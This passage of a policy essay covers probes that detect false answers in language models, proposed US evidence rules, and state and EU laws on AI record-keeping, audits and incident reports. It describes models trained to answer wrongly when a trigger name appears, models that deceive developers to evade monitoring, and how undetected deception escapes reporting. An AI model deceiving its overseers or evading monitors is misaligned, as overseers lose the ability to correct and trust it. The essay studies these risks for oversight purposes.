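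A method might still work well on real AI systems even if someone can imagine a case where it fails. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The models evidently still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

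Gorbett and colleagues' results are less encouraging. For 9.1% of false claims, two models' probes both accepted the claim, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims that both probes had accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data but only about 65% on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

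In both studies, the researchers knew which claims were true, so they could see where the probes failed. They could not score a probe this way on a question that only the AI can answer.

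## Laws on what must be recorded, disclosed and tested

Virginia could retest hundreds of old convictions only because one scientist had attached swabs to her paperwork. A law can make institutions keep such evidence even when nobody there wants to. Four questions help to judge how useful a law would be to somebody trying to show that an AI system was wrong:

1. Must anyone keep the raw record?
2. May an outsider test the system?
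3. Must anyone test it on cases with known answers?
4. Must anyone go on measuring directly?

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers experts who use software, as in the Anderson case, but it doesn't clearly cover the software's output when no expert presents it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

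In August 2025 the judiciary published the committee's proposed Rule 707 for comment. The proposal required machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's standards when a party offered it without an expert and it would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

The proposal would have made the party that wanted to use the output prove that it was reliable, but it did not oblige anyone to keep records or let an opponent test the system. Under a draft note in Furman (2025), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, judges should usually exclude results that nobody can explain, but the party could still get them admitted by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. That would have given developers a good reason to run tests with known answers and publish the results.

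### Objections from both sides of the bar

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. Above the Law reports that lawyers who bring class actions against companies and lawyers who work for companies both objected at a hearing in January 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated".

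In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the foundation also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For instance, a party might prefer a machine to an expert whom the other side could cross-examine. The committee had drafted a note saying it did not intend this and that the standards would be hard to meet without an expert.

The vote to publish the proposal was 8–1, with only the Justice Department opposed. It argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. They have the better argument about the text, because Rule 702 is written for witnesses and a printout is not a witness. It is harder to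 say how often this gap matters, because if judges admit AI output without discussing its reliability, few written rulings will mention it.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

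The narrower wording addresses the complaint about printouts, but it might leave out a program like Horizon, because the draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and Horizon mostly added up transactions. In 2025 the committee had rejected a similar narrowing, to "machine learning", because it wanted the rule to cover other sophisticated software.

The preference for an expert's explanation is also questionable. A system can be wrong even when an expert sincerely describes in detail how it is supposed to work. It would be better to treat results on known cases as the normal proof and the expert's explanation as a supplement.

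### The October meeting

The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which lists the proposals the judiciary published for comment in August, does not include the rule.

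When Furman's committee met again in Boston on October 15, it opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are a separate problem because the party offering one denies that AI made it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the working draft of Rule 901(c), which the committee has not approved. Under the draft, a party who called a recording fake would first need enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

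OpenAI's policy counsel told the panel that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. If she is right, courts will depend on a recording's history. The committee's reporter has suggested several signs that could support a challenge, including a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held it. A party can point to most of these only if somebody kept the raw record.

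It is not clear how common such fakes are. In a survey, 15 of 931 federal judges said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. This count leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings.

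Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead of a new reliability rule, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to what an AI told them. The rule's existing exceptions would then help courts decide which AI statements to admit. This would stop a police officer from simply repeating a chatbot's conclusion. But the exceptions were designed for people, and some of them admit records because a business made them routinely, which was also true of Horizon's accounts.

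Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027. In Canada, Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is moving ahead with its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases.

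### The first draft of a police report

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 524 has required police forces that use AI to write reports to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from. The report must state that AI helped to write it, and an officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

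Axon, which makes body cameras, sells the most prominent AI program for writing police reports. The program, Draft One, turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save the original draft. An Axon manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

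Suppose a report says that a suspect reached for his waistband. If only the final version survives, a defence lawyer can't tell whether the officer remembered this or accepted it from the AI. The first draft would show whether the AI or the officer wrote the sentence, though not whether the suspect did it. If the AI wrote it, the lawyer can check whether anything in the recording supports it and ask the officer whether he saw it himself.

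SB 524 does not protect the officer's own memory as a check on the draft. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may come to remember the event as the draft describes it, much as fingerprint examiners found features in a blurred print after seeing a clear one. A stronger rule would have officers write or dictate a few sentences before seeing the draft, and keep those sentences along with it. The law also does not require anyone to measure how often the drafts are wrong. A police force could do this by having people compare a random sample of drafts with the full recordings.

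### Reports and audits for frontier developers

Three states have passed laws on companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

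Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement is especially relevant to evaluation awareness. But the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so deception that its monitors miss goes unreported.

SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could then find out later what a company knew. The law does not require developers to keep the transcripts and test results behind those documents, which an outsider would need to repeat the analysis.

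New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The deadline is shorter than California's, which would help in an emergency, but neither deadline helps with incidents that the developer never notices.

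Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can do. An auditor who only compares a company's documents with its framework may learn only that the company kept its promises, just as laboratories could comply with the ASB 018 standard without finding the limits of their DNA software. An auditor who can plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch would learn whether the safeguards work.

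### Logs under the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically while they run. These include many systems used in policing, hiring and medical devices. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but later amendments delayed them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

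Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a criminal case. The search that led police to Angela Lipps took place before a judge signed the warrant on July 1, 2025. A log of it kept for only six months would have been gone by early January, about a week after she left jail and more than eight months before she sued.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition, the act requires logs to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data for searches that led to a match. Such a log would have shown Fargo's detectives that West Fargo had searched with the picture on the fake card. But the minimum log leaves out the pictures from searches that found nobody, so an auditor can't rerun those searches to see how many culprits the software missed. Privacy is a good reason not to keep everyone's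 face, but a small random sample of failed searches would be enough to estimate the miss rate.

The act also requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds set in advance. ASB 018 has no such requirement. Suppliers usually choose the thresholds and run the tests themselves. Regulators can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. People wronged by a system have no general right to test it.

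### What litigants could not obtain

In court, people challenging an AI system often have to ask its owner for the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over DNA software, sentencing, immigration, insurance and copyright. It identifies ten recurring arguments about access and seven things one side tends to have and the other lacks: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

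They also surveyed all 24 proceedings they found in which someone contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, the program used in the Anderson case. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. This is strong evidence about TrueAllele but weaker evidence about AI in general, because the other cases are illustrations, not a random sample. It also doesn't show that all 21 refusals were mistaken, since a defendant who can run a program on known samples may not need its code.

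The reasons for refusing disclosure can be hard for any defendant to overcome. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeals court held in 2015 that the defence expert's evident understanding of TrueAllele's published method undercut her claim that she needed the code. An expert who understood less would presumably have struggled to explain why the code mattered. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22", in which a party needs evidence to justify a request for evidence. Subpostmasters who had to identify a fault in Horizon before they could see its error log were in the same position.

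Disclosing a program's code in one case can help defendants in later cases. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to TrueAllele's code after the defence pointed to the fault in New York City's FST program. If a judge in an earlier case had not given experts access to FST's code, the defence would not have had its best example of a fault that people can't find by reading only the published method.

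Courts sometimes require a warning about a program instead of disclosure of how it works. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although the defendant could check only his answers and not how the program weighed them. The court required future scores to come with written cautions, including that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads that caution learns that the score might be wrong, but not how often or in which direction.

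Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another. A company that wants to protect its model might let an expert query it, and provide user logs and enough computing power to run many tests. They propose that courts weigh requests by relevance, proportionality and necessity, and that the legal claim set a baseline for access. This is a sensible way to resolve many disputes, but the substitutes have limits. Query access would not have helped Lipps's lawyers if the database had changed since the search. Querying is also impossible once a developer has deleted or replaced the model.

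### Cost, secrecy, privacy and security

Keeping records often costs little. A 1,000-word police report is about six kilobytes of plain text, so a million first drafts would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Video takes far more space, and staff have to find and disclose the right files. Expert witnesses are the larger expense. Critics of Rule 707 feared that requiring them would favour rich litigants, and that parties would use reliability hearings to delay cases. Publishing the results of known-answer tests would reduce both problems, because one good study can serve hundreds of cases.

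Trade secrets rarely justify refusing access entirely, because judges can limit who sees the code and what they may do with it. SB 53 offers another compromise, letting a company withhold details from its competitors but requiring it to keep those details for five years.

Privacy is a more serious objection because the people in the records are often not involved in the dispute. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the evidence included other people's conversations with ChatGPT. Courts can order a sample with the names removed, as the court did in this case with 20 million conversations. A law can also base how long a record is kept on how long it is needed. SB 524 requires the first draft to be kept as long as the report, and the EU could require police to keep the log of any facial recognition search that led to an arrest until the case and any appeals are over.

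Security is the hardest objection to disclosure to answer. Publishing a full account of how a developer's monitors work could help someone evade them, and publishing a detailed test of a model's knowledge of weapons could be dangerous. Giving a vetted auditor confidential access reduces that risk, but the public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Auditors could at least publish how many problems they planted and how many the developer caught, which would give an attacker little help.

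None of the six measures in the table requires anyone to go on measuring directly once an AI system has taken over.

| Law | In force | Raw record kept? | Outsider may test? | Known-answer tests required? | Direct measurement required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 707 (May 2026 draft) | Not adopted | No | No, but the other side gets notice | No, though they could help prove reliability | No |
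| California SB 524 | January 2026 | Yes: first draft and audit trail, as long as the report | No | No | No, but an officer must vouch for the facts |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Partly: unredacted information behind published documents, for five years | No | No set tests | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mainly published frameworks and incident reports | No general right | No set tests | No |
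| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Depends partly on what auditors require | An independent auditor examines the developer each year | Depends on the audit | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes: automatic logs, for at least six months | Regulators, under certain conditions | Yes, usually run by the supplier | No |
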